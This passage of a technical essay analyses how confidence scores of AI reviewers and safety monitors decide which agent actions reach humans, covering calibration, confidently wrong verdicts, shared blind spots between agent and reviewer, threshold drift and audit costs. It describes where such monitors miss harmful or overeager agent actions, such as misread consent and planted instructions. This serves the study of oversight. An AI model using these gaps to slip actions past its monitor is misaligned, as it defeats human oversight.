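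Training of this kind improves the ranking, so the sceptics are wrong to treat the fault as permanent. The gain is much smaller outside mathematics, where AUROC rose by only about 0.06. Fine-tuning alone nearly halved the calibration error on other subjects but made the ranking there worse, so a developer who checked only calibration would have judged it a success. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers, the usual way to train reasoning models, left the model slightly better calibrated on mathematics and worse elsewhere. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe themselves consistently, cites earlier evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning can degrade calibration.

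Wang and colleagues explain that the Brier penalty needs the extra stage because reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens only what the model produces. Before training, fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, so the model seldom received the reward for writing a low number.

Cacioli met the same obstacle with Gemma 3 4B. In the planned experiment, the model learned to state confidence scores based on how often it succeeded over ten runs, but only on questions that it usually got right. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. In an unplanned follow-up, adding questions that the model usually got wrong raised AUROC to 0.77, above the token-based score's 0.70. However, this also made the model state almost nothing but 5% or 95% and lowered its accuracy on trivia by 7.5 percentage points.

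For a reviewer of agents' actions, low-confidence examples are scarcer still. Suppose it allows everything, and 0.2% of the actions are harmful. If it states 99.8% confidence every time, its average Brier penalty is about 0.002. If it could identify every harmful action it had wrongly allowed, the penalty would be 0. Finding all the dangerous errors therefore lowers the penalty by only about 0.002 per action, an incentive that larger effects could easily obscure during training. A developer can add many more harmful examples to the training data. The reviewer's stated confidence will then be too low for everyday traffic, but temperature scaling or a similar correction can fix that without changing how actions rank by confidence.

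The labels are harder to fix. Training and recalibration both treat a verdict as right unless someone has found it wrong. If a reviewer allowed a harmful command and nobody noticed, that case enters the data as a success, and recalibration raises the reviewer's confidence on similar commands.

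## Whether confidence drops on the errors that matter

A confidence threshold can catch only the mistakes that the reviewer is unsure about. If the reviewer allows a harmful command with 99% confidence, the command runs and nobody sees it. The number of harmful actions that get through this way is

$$\text{harmful actions} \times \text{miss rate} \times P(\text{confidence} \ge \tau \mid \text{miss})$$

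where $\tau$ is the threshold and the last factor is the share of misses that are confident. Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are harmful and the reviewer misses four of them. If it is confident about one of the four, one harmful action runs. If it is confident about all four, escalation achieves nothing. Average calibration hardly registers the difference, because four verdicts in 10,000 change the expected calibration error (ECE) by less than 0.1 percentage points. Good calibration on trivia questions is even weaker evidence about those four actions.

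### A judge that is usually unsure when it is wrong

JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe, takes instructions, the material to judge and a list of permitted labels, and returns a probability for each label rather than text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used the highest probability as JEV's confidence and compared JEV with sixteen other judges on about 5,000 judgments. The language models among those judges had to write out their probabilities, so their confidence was verbalized. The table shows how well JEV's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

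| What JEV judged | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everyday pairs of responses | 0.88 |
| Pairs written in the same style | 0.84 |
| Answers checked against supplied evidence | 0.83 |
| Pairs whose wrong answer is more elaborate | 0.76 |
| Difficult pairs with one objectively correct answer | 0.73 |
| Pairs that test explicit formatting instructions | 0.57 |
| Free text with nothing to check it against | 0.50 |

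JEV made few of its errors on pairs with high confidence. A 90% confidence threshold for skipping human review would have let through 21% of its errors on everyday pairs and 12% on difficult ones. The shares were 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was the most accurate judge on everyday pairs, so picking a reviewer by accuracy can leave an operator with more high-confidence errors.

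Polished writing made JEV's confidence less reliable. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, 7.9% of the verdicts with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. A dangerous command in a tidy, well-commented script might similarly mislead an action reviewer, but Li and colleagues did not test JEV on agents' actions.

JEV matched GPT-6 where it could read the verdict directly from the text, and trailed by 7 to 28 points where it had to work the verdict out, as in code, mathematics and logic puzzles. Most of those errors came with low confidence, so escalation worked well. The researchers fixed a 90% threshold in advance and sent every less confident verdict to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, this escalated 31.5% of the cases, which contained 85% of JEV's errors. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone,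 and cost 41% as much. On two other sets of pairs, where JEV was much weaker, the researchers fitted each threshold to 100 labelled pairs. The combination exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy there, but had to escalate 74% of the cases.

### How often other judges are confidently wrong

Tian and colleagues tested fourteen models on JudgeBench, the source of the difficult pairs in the table above. ECE is in percentage points.

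| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 18.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 |

The accuracy column is for the stated-confidence runs. Guessing between two answers should give 50%, so the lower scores for Llama and Mistral suggest that the scoring counted other things besides wrong picks as errors, which would also inflate their calibration error. For nine of the fourteen models, repeating the judgment ten times gave worse calibration than asking for a confidence number.

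Because ECE gives equal weight to verdicts that no operator would act on, Tian and colleagues propose a measure of their own, the TH-Score. It uses only verdicts whose confidence lies within 10 points of either end of the scale:

$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,a - 0.5} - 1\right) \times s$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of those verdicts and $s$ is their share of all verdicts. The score is zero when the extreme verdicts are no better than coin flips and negative when they are worse. Measuring only the ends of the scale suits triage. But the published scores are about half what the formula gives, and some differ between tables, so the underlying accuracies are a better guide.

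We can use those accuracies to estimate the share of each model's errors made with high confidence, if we assume that nearly all the extreme verdicts were at the high end. GPT-4.1 gave extreme confidence to 38% of its verdicts and was right on 83% of them, so it made about 17% of its errors with high confidence. The share is about 34% for Llama-3.3-70B and about 90% for Mistral-Nemo. Sending verdicts below a confidence threshold to humans would therefore catch most of GPT-4.1's errors but only about 10% of Mistral-Nemo's.

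The researchers also tried to improve confidence with an ensemble. A "fuser" model reads the decisions, confidence scores and written explanations of several judges, then gives its own verdict and confidence. The best fuser, Qwen3-235B, raised accuracy to 86.3% and lowered ECE to 6.4 points. Among simpler ways of combining the same judges, majority voting reached 80.0% accuracy with an ECE of 10.8 points, and the best weighted vote reached 81.7% with an ECE of 8.5 points. The fuser therefore improved on the best weighted vote by 4.6 points of accuracy and about 2 points of ECE.

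The paper's headline accuracy gain of 47 points is for Mistral-Nemo, which rose from 20.3% to 67.4% once it could read the other judges' work, but remained well below a plain majority vote. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, were worse calibrated as fusers than alone.

### Safety classifiers and reviewers of agents' work

Answering this question for agents requires a reviewer's confidence scores on the harmful commands it allowed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published miss rates for their action reviewers, but not those scores. The nearest evidence comes from chat filters, code reviewers and agents that assess their own work.

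*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models that classify chat messages as safe or unsafe, on twelve datasets. Several gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%. Average ECE ranged from 14 to 29 points on users' prompts and from 11 to 28 points on chatbots' replies. ECE also depended on which chatbot had written the reply. Llama-Guard2's was 5.8 points on replies from a Qwen model and 39.4 on replies from Zephyr. An action reviewer's calibration could shift similarly when a company switches to a new agent.

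On prompts designed to get around safety training, the filter WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9 points, although its F1 score was 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.) The misses need not have been confident, though Liu and colleagues treat the high ECE as a reliability problem. If F1 was calculated for the unsafe class, as is usual, at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the error rate, so at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. A high ECE under attack can therefore mean that the filter was unsure, which is what an operator who escalates doubtful cases would want.

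Code review is closer to action review. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had four models review patches (proposed code changes) that a coding agent had written. For each issue, one patch passed the tests and one failed. The reviewers stated the probability that a patch would fail. In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch was as bad as rejecting a good one. In the other, it was ten times as bad, so a reviewer should reject any patch with at least a 9.1% chance of failing.

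The published losses imply a minimum share of bad patches that the reviewers were confident would pass. Under the high-cost prompt, applying the 9.1% cut-off to the probabilities from GPT-5.5 in Codex gave an average loss of 3.53 per issue. Rejecting the good patch adds only 1 to an issue's loss, so at least 2.53 of the average must have come from accepting bad patches, each of which adds 10. GPT-5.5 therefore rated at least a quarter of the bad patches more than 90% likely to pass. The share was at least 14% for DeepSeek and Mistral, and at least 2% for Grok.

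Under the equal-cost prompt, at most 2.25% of all patches met the same cut-off. Half the patches were bad, so no reviewer can have been that confident about more than 4.5% of the bad ones. The costs are irrelevant to whether a patch works, yet mentioning them made GPT-5.5 confident about many more bad patches. Good average estimates did not prevent this, since GPT-5.5 had the best Brier score of the four when the prompt asked only for the risk. Kudum and colleagues can't tell whether the models copied the printed threshold or chose an action first and then wrote a risk estimate to match. An operator can reduce the problem by asking for the risk in a prompt that does not mention costs. However, a failed test is much less serious than a deleted database, and the share of bad patches was set by design.

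Agents that assess finished work are also overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted success for 77% of tasks, but the true success rate was 22%. Asking the model to look for bugs tended to give the best calibration, which suggests that a reviewer should look for reasons to block an action.

*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) tested confidence screening on harmful outputs, such as unsafe dosage recommendations and financial advice that broke the rules. Screening by the agent's own calibrated confidence reduced harm only marginally, so most of the harmful outputs must have had enough confidence to pass. Adding checks at run time cut harm to 10–13% of the original level.

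How easy an agent's errors are to detect depends on how it fails. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) trained a confidence estimator on the step-by-step records of agents that query medical databases. The estimator's AUROC was 0.92 for the two agents whose failures filled the record with error messages, and 0.76 for GPT-4o, whose rare failures looked like its successes. A better agent's mistakes may therefore be rarer but harder for a reviewer to detect.

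### Misread consent and missing context

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer misread consent. It found what the company calls "approval-shaped evidence" but didn't check whether the approval covered the scale of the damage. The reviewer could easily be highly confident in such a mistake, because it has interpreted the command correctly and found an apparent reason to allow it. OpenAI's reviewer also weighs the user's authorization, so it could make the same mistake.

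The error rates of auto mode's two passes imply that the first pass had flagged about six in ten of the real overeager actions that eventually got through. The sample is very small, but it suggests that in many consent errors the reviewer is not confident at first and becomes confident when the second pass reasons its way to an approval.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guardrails can tell authorised from unauthorised uses of the same operation. Each of its 40 invented scenarios required four decisions. A model that reviewed the cases directly got all four right in 22 scenarios, a method called schema review did so in 34, and a structured version of the review did so in none. These results measure verdicts rather than confidence, but they show how much judgements about permission depend on the form of the review.

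A reviewer can in principle notice that a request such as "clean up old branches" is ambiguous, because the wording itself allows more than one reading. Its answers may then vary across repeated runs, and its confidence may fall. But when context is missing, the prompt may contain nothing that looks doubtful. Suppose an agent deletes a branch called "feature-12", and in 98 of 100 such cases the branch belongs to the user, while in the other two it belongs to a colleague. If the reviewer gets the same text in all 100 cases, it will report the same confidence in each, and "allow, 98%" is perfectly calibrated. Yet no confidence threshold can separate the two cases in which a colleague loses work from the other 98.

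Models often don't lower their confidence even when crucial information is missing. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 free-text answers, half of them containing invented claims, with no source to check them against. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were right 54%, 54% and 56% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 91%, 94% and 96%. If their confidence had reflected the missing source, it would have been close to 50%. On summaries that came with the original document, all three were right about 69% to 70% of the time. The two sets differ in other ways, so the missing document may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

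Anthropic designed auto mode's reviewer to work without the output of the agent's commands, because that output can contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Adding the output and the agent's messages also made the reviewer worse at spotting overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read.

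Delegation creates a similar gap because when one agent hands a task to another, the instruction replaces the user's message, and everything the second agent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task at the handover, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user asked for. For "feature-12", looking up the branch's owner would settle the verdict without a confidence score.

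### When reviewer and agent are wrong together

A harmful action usually reaches the reviewer because the agent has already misjudged it. If the reviewer has similar training, it may misjudge the action for the same reason and be just as confident. Companies use closely related models for both roles. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) described a system at OpenAI in which the code reviewer and code generator were part of the same Codex model. In Claude Code, the agent and the reviewer are both Claude models. Giving the reviewer a separate task and hiding the agent's explanations makes it more independent, but the two models still share any blind spots that come from their similar training.

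To measure such overlap, researchers have to allow for agreement by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Error consistency is the excess over that figure, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If the two models are right or wrong together on 94% of cases, $k$ is 0.67. When one model is wrong, the other is then also wrong 70% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

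Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as disagreement. They had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models resemble good judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

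Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. The evidence is correlational and comes from exam-style questions, so we can't use it to estimate how often a reviewer repeats an agent's mistake about a shell command. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found the same pattern in more than 350 models.

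Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took the 84 ratings on which JEV was most confidently wrong, twelve from each of seven datasets, and checked what three low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had answered. Those models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so 94.8% of the time. For Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, the low-priced models repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

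Some of this agreement may reflect doubtful labels. Several people had rated 72 of the confident errors, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of them. But Rao and Callison-Burch also found that passing JEV's uncertain verdicts to another judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

This seems to conflict with the success of escalation in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, where GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors on the difficult pairs. Those pairs have objectively correct answers that a stronger model can work out, whereas most of the ratings concern quality, where there is less to work out. The two studies agree about the most confident verdicts. Li and colleagues found 2,332 cases with a confidence of 100%, and JEV got about 51 of them wrong. GPT-6 corrected at most two of those errors, because the two judges were either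 both right or both wrong on all but two of the cases. Many of the errors may be faults in the benchmark. When a person re-examined 26 evidence-checking answers that both judges had apparently got wrong, the evidence didn't support the label in 24.

So a second model is most useful for verdicts the first is unsure about. To find confident misses, an operator needs new information about the action or a random check of verdicts that looked safe. In the example of four misses in 10,000 actions, a random check would find about one miss per 2,500 actions checked.

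## How much depends on where the threshold is set

Even if a reviewer's confidence drops on most of its mistakes, the operator has to decide how low confidence must fall before a person checks the action. A small change in this threshold can multiply the number of actions people read. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends largely on how many harmful actions there are.

### What an extra catch costs

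Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a day, of which 20 are harmful. Its reviewer has two settings, with error rates taken from the two passes of Claude Code's auto mode. The cautious setting flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. The lenient setting flags 0.4% and misses 17%. In this example every flagged action goes to a person, whereas auto mode returns most flagged actions to the agent.

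| Setting | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions flagged | Total a person reads | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 848 | 18.7 | 867 | 1.3 |
| Lenient | 40 | 16.6 | 57 | 3.4 |

The cautious setting costs 810 more looks and catches 2.1 more harmful actions, so each extra catch takes about 390 looks. An operator who divides 867 by 19 gets only 46 looks per catch, which is misleading because the lenient setting would have made most of those catches anyway. The general formula is

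$$\text{looks per extra catch} = 1 + \frac{\text{rise in false alarm rate}}{\text{fall in miss rate}} \times \frac{\text{harmless actions}}{\text{harmful actions}}$$

The first fraction is 0.081/0.104, or 0.78, and describes the reviewer. The second describes the traffic, and it can change overnight.

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Looks, lenient | Looks, cautious | Extra harmful actions caught | Looks per extra catch |
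|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 852 | 0.2 | 3,900 |
| 20 | 57 | 867 | 2.1 | 390 |
| 200 | 205 | 1,020 | 21 | 39 |

At the earlier prices of \$2 for a look and \$10,000 for a harmful action, an extra catch costs about \$7,800, \$780 or \$78 in the three cases. The cautious setting therefore saves money in all three if people stop every harmful action they see. It loses money if fewer than about 1.6 in 10,000 actions are harmful, or fewer than about 3.1 in 10,000 if people stop only half of the harmful actions they see.

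Unless harm is common, almost all of the workload is false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. Even the lenient setting would produce 4,000, which would take about 133 hours to read at two minutes each.

Results at two settings also don't show what happens between them. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its safety training. On one family of attacks, a detector caught 11% at a false alarm rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. If all 20 harmful actions in the example were of this kind, moving from the first rate to the second would add about 220 false alarms and 18 catches, or about 13 human reviews per extra catch. The detector's AUROC for this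 family was 0.94, but that figure doesn't show where the jump occurs. At a false alarm rate of 1%, none of the internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although their average AUROC was as high as 0.96.

### When thousands of actions share a score

An operator can pick a point on such a curve only if the scores vary, and the confidence scores that models write out often vary little. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions and to rate their confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct.

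If the reviewer's 10,000 verdicts followed GPT-5.2's pattern, about 4,200 would have a confidence of exactly 95%. Changing the rule from "escalate below 95" to "escalate at 95 or below" would send all 4,200 to a person, while moving the threshold from 92 to 93 might add none. Confidence can cluster even more in small models. The retrained model in Cacioli's experiment almost always gave either 5% or 95%, about equally often, so any threshold between those values escalates about half the cases.

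Ties also distort limits on false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 estimate the probability that an email was phishing, and its estimates took 11 distinct values. The researchers used 2,000 legitimate emails to set thresholds for several false alarm targets, then tested those thresholds on new phishing, spam and legitimate mail.

| Target for false alarms | Actual false alarm rate | Unwanted emails caught |
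|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 72.9% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 97.0% |

Tightening the target false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.1% eliminated nearly all detection. Relaxing it from 1% to 5% changed nothing, because also flagging emails with the next score value would have pushed the false alarm rate on the calibration emails above 5%. When the researchers chose a threshold on ordinary validation data instead, a 1% target produced a 4% false alarm rate, probably because many legitimate emails had the same score as the cut-off. In the running example, that would mean about 400 false alarms instead of the 100 the operator had planned for.

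As one repair, Bista and colleagues averaged three runs of GPT-4o, which raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the share of unwanted emails caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, while false alarms stayed at about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random also raised GPT-4o's catch rate, but 17% of its decisions then depended on the random draw, which would be hard to explain to anyone whose command the reviewer stopped.

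*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) describes a fix that takes less computation and works for models that expose token probabilities. It averages over all the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "9" a 70% chance and "8" a 30% chance as the first digit, the tens contribute 87 to the score instead of 90. On film reviews, Qwen3-32B wrote only eight distinct confidence values, which limited the possible thresholds. One threshold withheld 23.6% of the reviews and gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next one passed 98% but withheld 39.7%. With the weighted digits, withholding 28.1% was enough to pass 98%.

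Scores in whole percentages also can't distinguish between very low risks. At the prices above, a person should see any action with more than a 0.02% probability of harm, but cut-offs of 0.02%, 0.1% and 0.9% all escalate the same actions, those scored 1% or more.

Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 actions score 0%. If their true average risk is 0.02%, about two of them are harmful, and if it is 0.1%, nine are, but both rates round to 0%. An operator could try to tell these rates apart by labelling actions from this group, but would need about 15,000 labelled actions, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.02%. A prompt that asks for odds, such as "one in 10,000", would at least let the reviewer express the difference, though it may give round odds too often, just as it does with round percentages.

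### What 52 cases can establish

The example has so far treated the error rates as exact. The lenient setting's 17% comes from nine misses among the 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic collected. For $k$ misses in $n$ independent cases, the exact 95% interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, runs between two quantiles of the beta distribution:

$$p_{\text{low}} = B^{-1}(0.025;\; k,\; n-k+1), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = B^{-1}(0.975;\; k+1,\; n-k)$$

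For nine misses in 52, the interval runs from 8.2% to 30.3%, slightly wider than the approximate range given earlier. The lower limit is the miss rate at which nine or more misses would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which nine or fewer would. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of the upper limit to decide which thresholds are safe.

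In the example, the lenient setting could therefore miss between 1.6 and 6.1 of the 20 harmful actions. An operator can predict people's workload much more accurately than the number of missed harmful actions, because the 0.4% false alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions. The 40 false alarms could plausibly be between 29 and 54.

The number of looks needed for an extra catch is even less certain, because it depends on the difference between two miss rates. The gap between 6.6% and 17% corresponds to five or six of the 52 cases. The true gap could plausibly be from 3 to 23 percentage points, so an extra catch could take from about 170 to 1,300 looks. At \$2 a look, the cautious setting is still worthwhile at either end of that range, but it might not be if 2 in 10,000 actions were harmful. Measuring a 17% miss rate to within 5 points would take about 220 real harmful actions.

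This uncertainty also affects estimates of the number of harmful actions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes correcting a judge's counts for its known error rates and including the uncertainty of the human-labelled sample in the result. Suppose people confirm 17 harmful actions in the lenient queue. Dividing by a catch rate of 83% gives about 20 in total, but given the interval for the miss rate, the total could be 19 to 24, even before any day-to-day variation. If nobody had read the queue and the operator had only the count of 57 flags, the range would be far wider, from about 3 harmful actions if the false alarm rate is 0.54% to about 33 if it is 0.29%.

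### When the scores move and the threshold stays

Changing the prompt, the reviewer model, the agent or the tasks can shift the scores while the threshold stays the same. If a new version of the reviewer gives 92 where the old one gave 95, a rule that escalates scores below 95 sends people thousands of routine actions. If scores rise instead, fewer actions are escalated, which is more dangerous because the shorter queue looks like an improvement.

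Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much the false alarm rate can change when only the tasks change. They set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts. For one detector, the false alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. At 27.2%, an operator who had planned for about 500 false alarms in the running example would get about 2,700. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back near 5%, but for Llama-2, whose original threshold had been much too low for those prompts, it also reduced the average share of attacks caught from 97% to 57%.

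*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found a similar result with a guardrail for AI agents. A threshold that raised no alerts on 192 harmless calibration cases flagged 7.8% of new harmless replies from one model, Luna, and 35.9% from another, Sol. Zero alerts in 192 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so chance can't explain either figure. The new cases used different request templates and source formats, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The stricter threshold also reduced detections for Luna from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

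Some thresholds still work when moved to new data. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, applied thresholds chosen on one dataset to another in 20 combinations. The measured violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of them and reached 15.5% in the other. The original thresholds had kept violations well inside the limit, which left room for the shift but made them inefficient on the new data. Thresholds in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) also stayed broadly on target when moved from one set of long factual answers to another. In the email study, Claude's threshold held in both directions between two sources of legitimate mail, while GPT-4o's false alarm rate reached 1.7% in one direction against a 1% target.

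These successes involved similar tasks or a generous margin. When a team gives an agent a new tool, its work can change more than the tasks did in those cases. A threshold can fail even when only the mix of tasks changes. Salem and colleagues found that changing the proportions of question groups made a standard threshold exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

Replacing the reviewer model can have larger effects. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals with the same prompt. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the proposals shared a single score, and 59% of those in the top 30% had been replaced by others. Rerunning a single version would have replaced about 45%, so much of that turnover was existing noise. But the clustering on one score was new, and no threshold can separate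 cases with the same score. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only its explanations would probably not have noticed the change.

GPT-5.5 scored proposals more strictly than GPT-5.4, and their scores fell on different sides of the cut-off for 33% of proposals. A correction fitted on fixed test cases reduced this to 19%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that all five version changes in a study of essay marking shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Neither study used agents' actions, but a reviewer with a fixed threshold is also vulnerable to score shifts between versions.

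When the data changes, the ranking of confidence scores often holds up better than their calibration. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a security guardrail's decision was right. On unfamiliar datasets they still ranked errors well, but the best of them had a calibration error of about 20 points. An operator in this position needs fresh labels to find the new cut-off.

A few labels from a new task may be enough to improve on the old task's correction. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared a correction fitted on the old task with one fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task, across 1,176 transfers between tasks, mostly with small judges. The "harm rate" was 34% for the old correction and 9% for the new one. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled cases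 alone. However, 16 cases are too few to establish a miss rate, and if drawn at random from agent traffic, they would almost certainly all be harmless.

### Three ways to choose the threshold

An operator can fix the threshold's value, fix the number of human reviews per day, or derive the threshold from costs. The three approaches give very different results if harmful actions rise from 20 to 200 a day.

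| Method | What stays constant | What happens as harm rises |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | the error rates, if the scores don't drift | looks and misses both grow |
| Fixed daily budget | the number of looks | the miss rate rises sharply |
| Cost-based | the most the operator will pay to prevent a harm | looks can outgrow the staff, or outdated probabilities hide the change |

With a fixed threshold value at the lenient setting, the queue grows from 57 to 205 cases and misses grow from 3.4 to 34. The reviewer still catches 83% of the harmful actions, and the operator can tell from the longer queue that something has changed. This approach fails if nobody can read the extra 148 cases.

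A fixed budget prevents that overload. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, treat review capacity as a limit on false alarms and look for the monitor that catches the most misuse within it. A budget of 57 reviews also depends only on the order of the scores, so drift that moves them all together doesn't affect it. But even with a perfect ranking, 57 reviews can cover at most 57 of the 200 harmful actions. At least 143 run without review, which raises the miss rate from 17% to at least 72%. Because the queue stays the same length, the only warning is that most of the cases in it are now harmful, up from 29% the day before. An operator with a fixed budget should therefore track that share.

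A daily budget is harder to apply in real time because the 57 riskiest actions are known only when the day is over, and by then most of them have run. In the prompt-injection cases that Pramod and colleagues built, the median window between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completed harm was two messages. So the operator has to set the threshold from previous days' scores, and a busy morning can use up the budget before the afternoon.

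When the system flags more actions than people can read, what happens to the unread ones matters more than the exact threshold. Suppose the lenient setting flags 205 actions, people read 57 picked at random, and the system blocks the other 148. About 120 of those 148 are harmful and 28 are harmless. At \$20 per wrongful block, blocking them all would cost about \$570, while letting them all run would cost about \$1.2 million.

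A cost-based threshold should adapt, because the probability of harm for every action depends on the base rate:

$$\text{odds of harm given the evidence} = \text{base odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

If 2 in 10,000 actions are harmful, an average action is exactly at the 0.02% cut-off, so any evidence of safety is enough to let it run without human review. If 20 are harmful, the evidence has to be ten times as likely to appear with a harmless action as with a harmful one. If 200 are harmful, it has to be about a hundred times as likely, and the rule may send people far more actions than they can read.

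If the operator calibrated the reviewer when there were 20 harmful actions a day and nobody updates it, the reviewer will report about a tenth of the true risk when there are 200 a day. An action with a true risk of 0.1% will score 0.01% and run without human review at a time when review is most valuable.

Test sets are a poor place to choose a threshold based on penalties for errors. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model score the risk of 125 deliberately difficult agent actions on a scale of 0 to 100. Escalating at a score of 10 or more flagged 88% of the safe actions, and escalating at 35 or more flagged 26%. Turan set the penalty at 1 for a false alarm, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should be blocked. Escalating nearly everything gave the lowest total penalty.

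Turan notes that the 50-to-1 ratio drives this result, but the mix of cases also contributes. Of the 125 actions, 83 (66%) were dangerous, so escalating everything carries an average penalty of 0.6 per action, and allowing everything carries 14.5. If dangerous actions of the same kinds made up only 0.2% of the traffic and the penalties stayed the same, allowing everything would have the lower average, at 0.04 per action compared with about 1.0 for escalating everything.

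### Random audits and planted test cases

Misses are harder to monitor than false alarms because people read every false alarm, but nobody reads the actions the reviewer allows. At the lenient setting, the reviewer allows about 9,943 actions, of which 3.4 (0.03%) are harmful. An auditor who checks 100 of them at random has about a 3% chance of finding a harmful one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check about 8,800 actions spread over many days, at a cost of roughly \$17,500.

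Even if an audit of 100 allowed actions finds no harmful ones, up to 3% of all allowed actions could also be harmful, which would mean almost 300 misses a day. Such an audit could reveal that the reviewer had stopped working during a large attack, but not that its miss rate had doubled.

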